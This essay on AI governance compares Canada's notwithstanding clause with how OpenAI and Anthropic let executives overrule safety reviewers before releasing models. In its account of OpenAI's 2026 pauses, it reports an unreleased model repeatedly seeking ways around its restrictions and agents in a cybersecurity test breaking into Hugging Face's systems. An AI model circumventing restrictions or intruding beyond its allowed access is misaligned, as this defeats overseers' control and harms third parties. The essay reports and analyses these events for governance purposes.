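# Overruling a safety reviewer: the notwithstanding clause as a model for AI developers

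## What an override is, in a constitution and in an AI company

Many organisations have one body check what another wants to do. When the checker says no and someone senior wants to go ahead anyway, the organisation needs a rule for what happens next. Canada's constitution has an unusually explicit one. Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the bill of rights Canada adopted in 1982, lets an elected legislature keep a law in force despite certain Charter rights if the statute expressly says so. Canadians call this section the notwithstanding clause.

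Companies that build advanced AI systems have a version of the same problem. Before they release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, and a person or committee (the safety reviewer) assesses whether it is safe enough. A sign-off is the reviewer's recorded finding that a step may go ahead. A block is the reviewer's recorded finding that it should not go ahead, or not yet. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a block, and the override-holder is whoever can make that decision. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether senior managers at an AI developer could hold an override on something like the Canadian terms. Constitutional scholars write about legislatures and courts, and AI companies write about their own procedures, so neither group is responsible for the parallel drawn in this report.

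### How section 33 works

Charter rights have limits even without the clause. Section 1 allows reasonable restrictions, so a court hearing a challenge to a law asks whether the law restricts a right and, if so, whether the government can justify the restriction. If the government cannot, the court may declare that the law has no force. Section 33 lets a legislature avoid that result.

Under subsection 1, Parliament or a provincial legislature may declare in an Act that the Act, or one of its provisions, "shall operate notwithstanding" something in section 2 or sections 7 to 15 of the Charter. Section 2 protects fundamental freedoms such as expression, conscience and association. Sections 7 to 14 protect legal rights, such as the right not to be arbitrarily detained, and section 15 protects equality. *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024), a study for Canada's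 Library of Parliament, explains that the declaration must be express and must be made in an Act, so a cabinet cannot make one by regulation.

Under subsection 2, the law operates as it would if the named Charter provision were not there. Subsection 3 ends the declaration after five years, or earlier if the legislature chose an earlier date. The law then stays on the books but loses its protection. Subsection 4 lets the legislature re-enact the declaration, with no cap on the number of renewals, and subsection 5 applies the same five-year limit to each re-enactment.

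In 1987 the Supreme Court considered an Alberta law that barred hospital workers from striking. The Centre for Constitutional Studies (2020), in a prologue to a lecture by the former premier Peter Lougheed, recounts that the provincial government would have used section 33 if the Court had ruled against the law. The legislature would then have passed an Act declaring that the ban operated notwithstanding the freedom of association in section 2. The ban would have stayed in force despite the ruling, but the legislature would have had to vote again within five years or leave the ban open to challenge. The Court found no infringement, so Alberta did not need to use section 33.

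A legislature faces only light formal requirements when it invokes the notwithstanding clause. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* (1999), an official commentary that the department has kept up to date, describes "a requirement of form only", a reading that goes back to the Supreme Court's 1988 judgment in *Ford v. Quebec*. The legislature need not identify which parts of its law might infringe rights or give a justification, and it can list sections 2 and 7 to 15 of the Charter by number in a single declaration. However, a declaration protects a law only from the time of enactment onwards.

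Scholars use the term "weak-form review" for systems in which a legislature can lawfully have the last word over a court by passing an ordinary statute. Hartery notes in *Introduction to the Notwithstanding Clause Appeals Symposium* that Canada is often credited with starting the model, with the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia following.

The word "weak" fits only part of the Charter, because legislatures cannot use the clause to override several rights. These are the democratic rights in sections 3 to 5 (the right to vote and the rules on the sitting of legislatures), the mobility rights in section 6, and the language rights in sections 16 to 23, which include schooling in a minority language. The exclusion still has practical force. In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada accepted Quebec's use of the clause,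 but the Court held that part of the same law infringed section 3. Brosseau and Dodsworth also list section 28, which guarantees rights equally to men and women, as an exclusion. This is now doubtful, since most of the judges in the 2026 case declined to treat section 28 as a barrier to an override.

### The bargain of November 1981

The clause came out of a deadlock between Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau, who wanted a charter that courts would enforce, and several premiers, who objected that judges would then have the final say on policy. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies, Lougheed and others were thinking in particular of American court decisions that had obstructed the abolition of slavery and the New Deal. On 4 November 1981, with a conference in Ottawa close to collapse, the federal justice minister Jean Chrétien and the attorneys general of Saskatchewan and Ontario worked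 out a compromise in a kitchen of the conference centre. Axworthy, who was Trudeau's principal secretary at the time, recalls in *The Charter at 40* (2022) that Ontario's premier telephoned that night to say he would not support Ottawa in going ahead alone if Trudeau rejected the deal. Trudeau accepted, on condition that every override expire after five years. Nobody called the Quebec delegation during the night's negotiations, and the next day Quebec alone refused to sign.

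Some rights are exempt from the override partly because the framers attached special importance to them, as the Department of Justice explains, and partly because of bargaining power. *Mapping the Limitations of the Notwithstanding Clause* (Dumais, Scott and Buck, 2025) reproduces the briefing book that Trudeau took into the conference. It listed fundamental freedoms alongside democratic rights among the "cornerstones" that an override perhaps ought never to touch. Within three days, fundamental freedoms had become subject to the override at the provinces' request. Minority-language education remained exempt because, according to Axworthy, Trudeau would never have signed without it.

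The negotiators also considered stricter versions. Dumais and colleagues count nine kinds of limit on the override that governments discussed between 1980 and 1982, and the governments abandoned roughly half of them. One would have required 60% or two-thirds of a legislature to vote for an override, but it was dropped, so an ordinary majority is enough. Another would have allowed overrides of fundamental freedoms for only five years, after which an "objective group" would review whether they should continue. A federal paper of October 1981 also suggested that each declaration match a specific clause of the law to a specific section of the Charter, which is much more than *Ford* later required. The five-year limit survived, and the briefing book says it was meant to ensure review "by a subsequent legislature". No Canadian legislature may sit for longer than five years, so an election will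 normally fall between a declaration and its renewal.

Anyone drafting an override rule for an AI company would have much the same options as the Canadians who negotiated the notwithstanding clause. They could require a larger board majority, involve an outside panel, insist on specifics, or set an expiry date. The Canadian negotiators kept the requirements that an override be expressly declared and that it expire, and they gave no second body a vote.

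### How an AI company decides to release a model

In outline, a release decision goes from testing to a written report, the reviewer's finding, management's decision, and finally release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, describes these stages in some detail. The current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach.

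Each new frontier model first goes through automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. The framework defines a High and a Critical threshold in each area. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that acts as the safety reviewer. The group may decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it may ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work or an outside assessment.

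For a model over the threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with them in place. The group then assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk far enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews both reports, assesses residual risk, and then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A recommendation against release is a block, and the leadership would override it by releasing the model anyway.

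The stages are harder to tell apart at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a role in governing the company. Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release, though Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

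An override requires two separate acts, a finding by one party and a contrary decision by another. In Canada both are public documents, a judgment and a statute. OpenAI's procedure at least allows for both acts. Under Anthropic's, experts could record their concerns in the draft or the comments, but the officer closest to a reviewer's role is also one of the two people who decide. If that officer and the chief executive agree to go ahead, it is not obvious that an override has occurred.

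The order of events also differs. A Canadian law normally takes effect first, and a court rules on it later if someone brings a challenge. A safety reviewer normally reports before a model is released. An override in Canada therefore keeps an existing law in force, whereas an override at a developer lets a new release go ahead. An expiry date works well for a Canadian override because a law can lose its protection on a fixed date. It could also work for a model that a company runs on its own computers and can withdraw. It achieves very little if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because other people then have copies.

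### Six questions for any override rule

Despite these differences, a rule for either setting has to settle the same six points: who holds the power, whether it covers every finding or only some, whether it can be used before the reviewer has ruled, what formalities it requires, whether an override expires, and whether anyone can hold the person or body using it to account. The power might belong to a legislature, a board or a chief executive. The rule might require a signed document, reasons and disclosure, or only informal agreement in a meeting.

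| Question | Answer under section 33 |
|---|---|
| Who may override? | Parliament or a provincial legislature, by ordinary majority |
| Which findings? | Those under section 2 or sections 7 to 15 of the Charter |
| Must the reviewer have ruled first? | No |
| In what form? | An express declaration in an Act, without reasons |
| For how long? | Up to five years at a time, renewable indefinitely |
| Who judges the override-holder? | Voters; the role of the courts is unsettled |

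On the third question, a legislature may use the override before a court has ruled. CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reported in November that the Supreme Court had found such a pre-emptive override valid. On the last question, the politicians who wrote the clause relied on elections. Brosseau and Dodsworth record that Roy McMurtry, who was in that kitchen as Ontario's attorney general, called political accountability "the best safeguard" against misuse. The judges divided in 2026 on whether a court may also formally state that a protected law infringes rights while leaving it in force, and Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, thinks they left the question open.

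The comparison in the table depends on the reviewer being independent of whoever can overrule it. A court has this independence, since a premier who dislikes a ruling cannot dismiss the judge, cut the judge's pay or move the judge to other work. An internal safety reviewer at an AI company usually lacks it, because management hires the reviewer, sets the budget and can reorganise the team. An article in Lawfare argued that serious self-regulation at an AI company needs a body that can stand up to the chief executive, and added that, judging by OpenAI's history, even that might not be enough.

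OpenAI has a reviewer that is more separate from the company than its Safety Advisory Group is. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block any of the company's actions "relating to safety and security", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). But the Foundation has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so largely the same people sit on both sides of the review.

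## The view that reviewers advise and management decides

The simplest rule for a disagreement between a safety reviewer and management is that management decides. The reviewer reports what it found, and an executive treats the report as one input among several. Under this arrangement, called advisory review, management may accept or reject the findings without any special procedure. If Canada worked this way, a court's ruling on a Charter challenge would be an opinion that the government could ignore, and section 33 would be unnecessary. OpenAI's rules follow this view closely. Anthropic's come near it, with a complication about who shares the decision.

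### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

An appendix to the Preparedness Framework gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. These decisions include whether to release a model and whether to accept any residual risk. Leadership may also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the group cannot hold up a release by taking a long time over a review.

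Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, so the chair could presumably submit a recommendation that most members oppose.

The group does have some power of its own. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also approves the company's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and shape what staff test for. For a particular release, the group can recommend going ahead or ask for more evidence that the safeguards work. It can also find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

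The chief executive makes the final decision within management, though the board can reverse it or order a different course. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also gave the board and its Safety and Security Committee authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

Some of OpenAI's rules look stricter than advisory review, but leadership decides what is acceptable under them. A model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels without further measures to reduce it. A chief executive who wanted to release a model despite a block could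 simply conclude that the safeguards are sufficient. On paper, the company would have followed its framework, and no one would have to announce an exception.

This is quite different from the notwithstanding clause. A legislature that uses section 33 can keep its law without disputing the court's reading of the Charter. At OpenAI, an override would look like a disagreement about evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes the related complaint that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

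That version still seems to be in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision in August. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework from 7 October to 9 November.

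### Anthropic: is the officer's approval a second key?

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive share the final decision. How far the policy departs from advisory review depends on whether the officer holds a true second key. Some bank vaults have two locks and two key-holders, and either person can keep the vault shut by doing nothing. If the officer has that power, a refusal is a binding block, meaning one that management cannot lift.

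The wording supports this reading up to a point. It has both people make the determination and does not rank them. The officer's listed duties include approving development and deployment decisions, which presumably cannot go ahead if the officer refuses. The officer also makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so if the chief executive argued that one signature was enough, the officer could reply that the policy requires two. The chief executive could not rewrite the rule alone either, since the board must approve changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

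However, the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. It does not specify whether the release waits, the question goes to the board, or the chief executive prevails. It calls the officer "a designated member of staff" without stating who makes the designation or who can withdraw it. If the chief executive has that power, an officer who refuses to approve a release may soon be replaced, so requiring the officer's approval gives little protection. The officer could presumably complain through the company's channel for reporting breaches of the policy, which promises protection from retaliation, but no rule sends a deadlock to the board automatically.

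At most, a natural reading of the text gives the officer a veto, whose strength would depend on things the text leaves out. Anthropic could have settled the point in any of the four revisions it made to the policy between February and July 2026, but none of the changes it lists deals with disagreement between the two.

The experts who write and criticise the Risk Report only advise, since the chief executive and the officer may set their comments aside without any special step. These two can decide alone unless a decision to go ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already create. In that case, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

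The six questions for any override rule get these answers from the two companies:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override? | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together |
| Which findings? | Every recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group | Every internal comment on a Risk Report, with board and Trust approval if marginal risk plays a major role |
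| Must the reviewer have ruled first? | No | Experts draft each Risk Report before approval, but a release need not wait for the next report |
| In what form? | No special form for rejecting advice, but a written justification for accepting the risk | Approval of the Risk Report, with no special form for rejecting comments |
| For how long? | No expiry; OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models | No expiry; a new Risk Report every three to six months |
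| Who judges the override-holder? | The board, which may reverse a decision | The board and the Trust, which receive the decision afterwards |

At both companies, a decision to release a model stands until someone acts to change it, whereas an override under the Canadian clause lapses unless renewed. A periodic report gives management an occasion to reconsider the decision but does not require it to.

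### The case for one accountable executive

One good argument for advisory review is that reviewers are asked to consider only one side of the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to assess residual risk, but not what people would lose if the company withheld the model. Astra, for example, is a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI argued that models like this should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. A reviewer who looks only at residual risk will count the attacks that Astra might make possible and leave out the ones it might prevent. Someone has to weigh one against the other. Anthropic explicitly requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

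The point about narrow reviewers is fair, but a company could ask its reviewers to consider benefits too. Executives also have a blind spot. They see revenue and a lead over competitors, which benefit the company whether or not they benefit anyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". If reviewers lean towards caution and executives lean towards release, that is a stronger reason to hear both views than to give either group the last word.

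A better argument is that one person should be responsible for the decision. Suppose five people must each approve a release and it goes badly. Each can blame the other four, and the executive can add that the safety team cleared it. If one named person accepts the risk, the board, a regulator or a court knows whom to question. At OpenAI, the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for resourcing the framework, including extra work on safeguards. If a reviewer calls for another month of testing, leadership can pay for it.

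Management can also weaken a review by controlling its resources. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Either way, the Safety Advisory Group's advice can only be as good as the testing behind it, and management decides how much testing there is.

OpenAI's rules also do not quite make one named person accountable. The chief executive can delegate the decision, and the framework does not require the company to publish who made it. At Anthropic, two people share the decision, which allows some of the blame-shifting that a single decision-maker is supposed to prevent.

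Advisory status might also make reviewers more candid. When a finding automatically stops a product, everyone with a stake in the launch has a reason to pressure the reviewer before the finding is final. A reviewer who only advises can write down the worst plausible case and leave the decision to management. This seems plausible, but advisory status could also have the opposite effect, because reviewers who expect management to overrule them may stop pressing their objections, especially if they want another term.

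Speed is another argument for letting management decide. An AI company may need to decide something within hours, and a committee that can stall is a liability. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for emergencies, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. But OpenAI's current rules give the quickest decision to the safety, security and research teams, not the chief executive. Under a monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, these teams receive an automated alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

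The need for speed is therefore a strong argument for giving somebody clear authority to stop things, but a much weaker one for the power to override a block. An hour's delay may matter a great deal when a model is misbehaving. If a reviewer wants two more weeks before a launch, the company loses two weeks of sales and perhaps some ground to a rival. These losses matter, but they seldom require a decision the same day.

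### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

People who favour advisory review can also point to times when management did stop using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one. The company had given some of its staff access to an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task instead of each action separately.

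Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed low in severity. When it published its account, limited access had been back for several weeks with no serious circumvention.

As far as the account shows, no outside rule forced OpenAI to do this, so it is modest evidence that management can act on a warning by choice.

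The account does not identify who ordered the pause or mention the Safety Advisory Group, so leadership may have followed a recommendation or acted before there was one. The warning also came as a series of visible failures. A reviewer who blocks a launch is normally asking management to act on a forecast, and it is harder to give up a launch over something that has not happened yet. Because only a limited number of staff were using the model, the pause probably cost little revenue.

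OpenAI's later pauses were more disruptive. In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

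According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

An executive who ignored safety warnings would hardly have accepted those delays. But the episode also shows how much discretion advisory review leaves management, even under a rule that sounds absolute. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Some work on Astra continued under new controls that OpenAI itself judged adequate. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of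 its models reached that level, but in mid-August it was still planning the update.

That may have followed the rule faithfully, and the reviewers may have agreed with every step. The four posts that OpenAI published between 20 July and 1 September don't show whether either is true, because none mentions the Safety Advisory Group or names a decision-maker.

### The trace a rejected warning leaves

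The main objection to advisory review is that management can reject the advice without disclosing it. A Canadian legislature has to declare in an Act that it is overriding a right, but a chief executive approves a release in the same way whether or not they accept the reviewer's advice. People outside the company may never learn that there was a disagreement.

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds that a model's safeguards against biological misuse fall short and recommends a month's delay, and the chief executive releases the model the next day. OpenAI's rules would require it to keep an internal record of the group's decision and reasoning. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI must also use the group's recommendations to inform a written explanation of why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Employees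 may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The board's committee can demand reports, but no rule requires OpenAI to send it each recommendation that leadership rejects.

The public would get much less. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results, its reasoning for the decision, and any other context about the model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". An objection that leadership rejected was, almost by definition, not decisive. OpenAI may also redact or summarise what it publishes. It could keep all these promises by carefully explaining why the safeguards suffice, without disclosing that its own reviewers had disagreed. If leadership had decided without the group, there would be no recommendation to disclose.

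This weakens the argument for a single accountable executive. Knowing who decided is useful, but people judging that person would also want to know what the reviewers advised. Without that, outsiders can't tell an executive who released a model against advice and had bad luck from one who followed advice that turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's internal record reaches more people. When the chief executive and the officer inform the board and the Trust of a decision, they must include the internal feedback on the Risk Report. An expert's written objection should therefore reach people outside management without anyone having to ask for it. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Each new report must also discuss how the company decided on certain internal deployments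 since the last report, and whether those decisions still appear reasonable.

Anthropic has not committed to publishing the internal feedback. The public gets the report, with each redaction noted. Staff who disagreed could speak up, since the company promises that its non-disparagement agreements will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns, but that puts the burden on individuals.

Outside review could fill part of the gap. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the Trust can request one at other times. The reviewers publish their disagreements with the report. But they receive it within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and they have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may well arrive after the decision. A review the Trust requests may stay private.

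Anthropic has sometimes voluntarily disclosed its own lapses. According to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), in October 2024 the company listed several ways it had fallen short of the policy's first version. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. This public record covers only small procedural lapses, and the company chose what to include.

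OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor might come across a disagreement between the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive, but finding one is not part of the announced task. Requiring every release announcement to state whether the group had recommended the release would be a more direct remedy, and it would leave the decision with management.

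## The view that management may overrule a block if it does so openly

A company could go further than adding a sentence to its release announcements. Under a declared override, it would treat any release against the reviewer's advice as unauthorised unless a named decision-maker expressly approves it in writing and discloses the decision to others. Management still makes the final decision, as it does under advisory review, but it has to disclose when it overrules the reviewer.

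Letting management openly overrule a block is the closest a company could come to the notwithstanding clause. Supporters of this arrangement can therefore draw on a long debate about why elected legislatures should be able to overrule courts, although the best-known argument in that debate is of no use to a company.

### Why let a legislature overrule a court?

Suppose a legislature bans hateful speech and a court rules that the ban violates freedom of expression. Sincere, well-informed people will disagree about whether the court is right. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron built his 2006 article *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* on such disagreements. He pointed out that judges disagree about rights too, and that they settle the matter by voting. Giving the decision to a court just replaces the votes of many elected representatives with those of a few judges. Waldron thought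 this was hard to justify to citizens, who have an equal say in choosing their representatives and very little in choosing their judges.

Waldron limited the argument to societies where elections and courts both work reasonably well, most people take rights seriously, and they disagree about rights in good faith. He aimed it at courts that can strike down a statute or refuse to apply it, not at weak-form review. But he disliked the wording of section 33, because a legislature that passes a law "notwithstanding" the Charter seems to admit that it is pushing rights aside. He thought legislators in these disputes usually care about the right as much as the judges do but disagree with them about what it requires.

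Dwight Newman, a Canadian constitutional scholar, reads the clause in a way that fits Waldron's picture. In *Preventing Constitutional Clauses from Disappearing*, a post from May 2026, he argues that section 33 exists mainly to let legislatures enforce their own reading of rights. The Supreme Court cited his earlier work in 2021, when a majority wrote that a legislature may use the clause to give continued effect to "its understanding of what the Constitution requires". Newman thinks the clause also lets provinces balance rights differently and lets governments act quickly when a ruling causes disruption. In 2017, for example, a court decision left some Saskatchewan families unsure whether their children could finish high school where they had started. The province said it was ready to use the clause, but an appeal court later made that unnecessary.

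*The Charter Dialogue Between Courts and Legislatures*, a 1997 article by Peter Hogg and Allison Bushell, examined what legislatures did after courts struck down their laws under the Charter. In most cases the legislature responded, often with a new law that pursued the same aim but restricted the right less. Hogg and Bushell called this exchange a dialogue. Section 33 helped make it possible, but legislatures could usually get most of what they wanted without using the section. Critics replied that a legislature that does what the court suggests is obeying the court rather than having a dialogue with it.

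Stephen Gardbaum and Mark Tushnet defended weak-form review as a system. In *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (2001), Gardbaum argued that a country need not choose between all-powerful legislatures and all-powerful courts, because under weak-form review each can catch the other's mistakes. In *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008), Tushnet added that judges may be able to enforce more ambitious rights, such as a right to housing, if legislatures can respond to their rulings. He also worried that the system might not last. Legislatures might never dare to override the courts, which would give courts the last word in practice, or they might override so routinely that the courts' rulings stop mattering.

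### What carries over to a company

A chief executive cannot use Waldron's main argument. Voters don't choose chief executives, and the people a model might harm have no say in who runs the company that built it. Shareholders do have a say, but that gives management authority over the shareholders' money, not authority to expose strangers to danger.

Newman's point about provinces fails for a similar reason. Charlie Buck, writing in Policy Options in February 2026, defended the clause because it lets provinces interpret rights differently from a federally appointed judiciary. If Quebec does so, the people affected are mostly Quebecers, who can vote the government out. But an attack that results from one AI developer accepting more risk than its rivals could hit anyone.

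A company's lack of an electorate also affects how much scrutiny its overrides should face. Newman argues that courts must not test whether a use of section 33 is justified, because that would hand the decision back to the judges. Justice Malcolm Rowe made the same point at the Supreme Court hearing on Quebec's secularism law, saying that if courts applied their usual test of justification to the clause, "33 goes poof". This is a good argument for an elected legislature, but a company has no comparable reason to stop outsiders from examining its grounds for an override.

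Reasonable disagreement carries over better to AI developers, because a safety finding depends partly on evidence and partly on a judgement about how much risk is too much. Two competent people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether real attackers would do as well as the testers did, or whether the model's help to defenders outweighs its help to attackers. Waldron's condition of good faith is harder to meet, because commercial pressure can sway even a sincere chief executive, nearly always towards release.

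Disagreements about risk also differ from disagreements about rights in that events can sometimes show who was right. If the executive expects no misuse over three months and the reviewer expects several cases, they can check the logs afterwards. That is a good reason to make overrides short. Checking helps much less with rare disasters, because a few months without one is very weak evidence about the risk.

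Gardbaum's and Tushnet's arguments carry over best to AI developers, since neither depends entirely on elections. Reviewers and executives make different mistakes, so it helps if each can challenge the other. A reviewer may also be willing to set a strict limit knowing that management can lift it if it proves too strict, though management would face some consequences for doing so.

Hogg and Bushell's cases suggest that a company should try a narrower release before overriding a block. Legislatures in those cases often responded to a court ruling by passing a narrower law. A company can similarly offer the model to fewer customers, monitor it more closely, or remove some of its abilities. Management needs an override only if the reviewer blocks the narrower release too.

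Waldron's complaint about wording also has a practical use. An executive who overrides a block may think the reviewer has overestimated the risk, or may accept the estimate and think the benefits are worth it. A company should make the executive say which. Otherwise the reasons can change later, depending on what went wrong.

### Victoria's demand for exceptional circumstances

A Canadian legislature needn't give a reason for an override, but the Australian state of Victoria asks for one, at least on paper. Its Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities is an ordinary statute, and section 31 lets Parliament declare that a law has effect despite being incompatible with Charter rights. The Victorian Government's official register entry, *Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities Act 2006* (2006), lists the Charter as in force, in a version from June 2022.

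*Of Parole and Public Emergencies* (Debeljak, 2022) explains that the member of Parliament who introduces an override must make a statement "explaining the exceptional circumstances" that justify it, but under subsection 9 the law is still valid if the member never does. Overrides expire after five years, and Parliament can renew them. The section records Parliament's intention that overrides will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and the official notes to the original bill gave threats to national security and states of emergency as examples. The Queensland Government's *Human rights*, a guide to that state's similar provision, gives war as an example.

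Victoria has not limited its overrides to emergencies. The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Corrections Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), a July submission to a parliamentary committee, counted four overrides in 20 years and found that none involved the kind of threat that overrides under the Charter were meant for. One concerned uniform rules for lawyers. According to Debeljak, another restricted parole for two named prisoners, and a later one restricted it for people who had killed police officers. Parliament passed its main COVID-19 emergency law without an override, although Debeljak thinks the pandemic would have qualified.

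The Commission wrote because the government wanted another override. The Supreme Court of Victoria had ruled on prisoners' right to at least an hour a day in the open air. Sadler reports in *Victoria Passes Prison Open Air Restrictions Despite Human Rights Concerns* that the court found many yards in high-security units inadequate. The government responded with a bill that let prison managers restrict the right for operational reasons, and it also wanted to limit the state's exposure to compensation claims. About Time, a newspaper for Australian prisoners, reported that the minister called this an "exceptional case". The bill also exempted the override from the five-year expiry, so it would last indefinitely. Parliament passed the bill with an amendment requiring a review within three years.

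A requirement to plead exceptional circumstances is a weak limit if nobody can reject the plea, and so is an expiry date that the override-holder can cancel in the same document. But the procedure did lead the minister to concede, in a formal statement, that some of the restrictions could not be justified under the Charter. A chief executive who rejects a safety recommendation under advisory review never has to make such a concession. The prospect of an override may also lead a government to change course. According to the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission (2025), a bill to limit claims over police informants was introduced in Parliament in 2024 with an override, which amendments then made unnecessary.

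Victoria's override provision, section 31, is also odd because Parliament doesn't need it to have the last word. Courts there cannot strike down a law under the Charter. They can only issue a formal declaration that it is inconsistent with rights, which leaves the law in force and requires the minister to reply in writing within six months. An override prevents even that declaration, and it removes the courts' duty to interpret the law in line with rights where possible. The main benefit to Parliament is therefore that courts can't criticise the law or soften it through interpretation. An official review in 2015 recommended repealing section 31, partly for this reason and partly because it had not restrained Parliament. A company that borrowed the idea should keep its reviewer testing and reporting for as long as an override lasts.

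### What companies already require when a rival takes risks

The closest thing to a declared override at an AI developer is a rule for responding to competitors. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a cautious company may lose business without making the world much safer. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules that set special conditions for going ahead in this situation.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as biological weapons if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first assess that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

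The rule resembles section 33 because OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was lowering its own standard, and could not just declare the old one met. But the rule has no expiry date, so OpenAI need not restore its safeguards if the rival improves. It also doesn't name the person who must make the announcement, or require OpenAI to publish what the Safety Advisory Group advised. The group is also supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards. A rival's recklessness could therefore make a release look acceptable in an ordinary review, without anyone formally lowering a standard.

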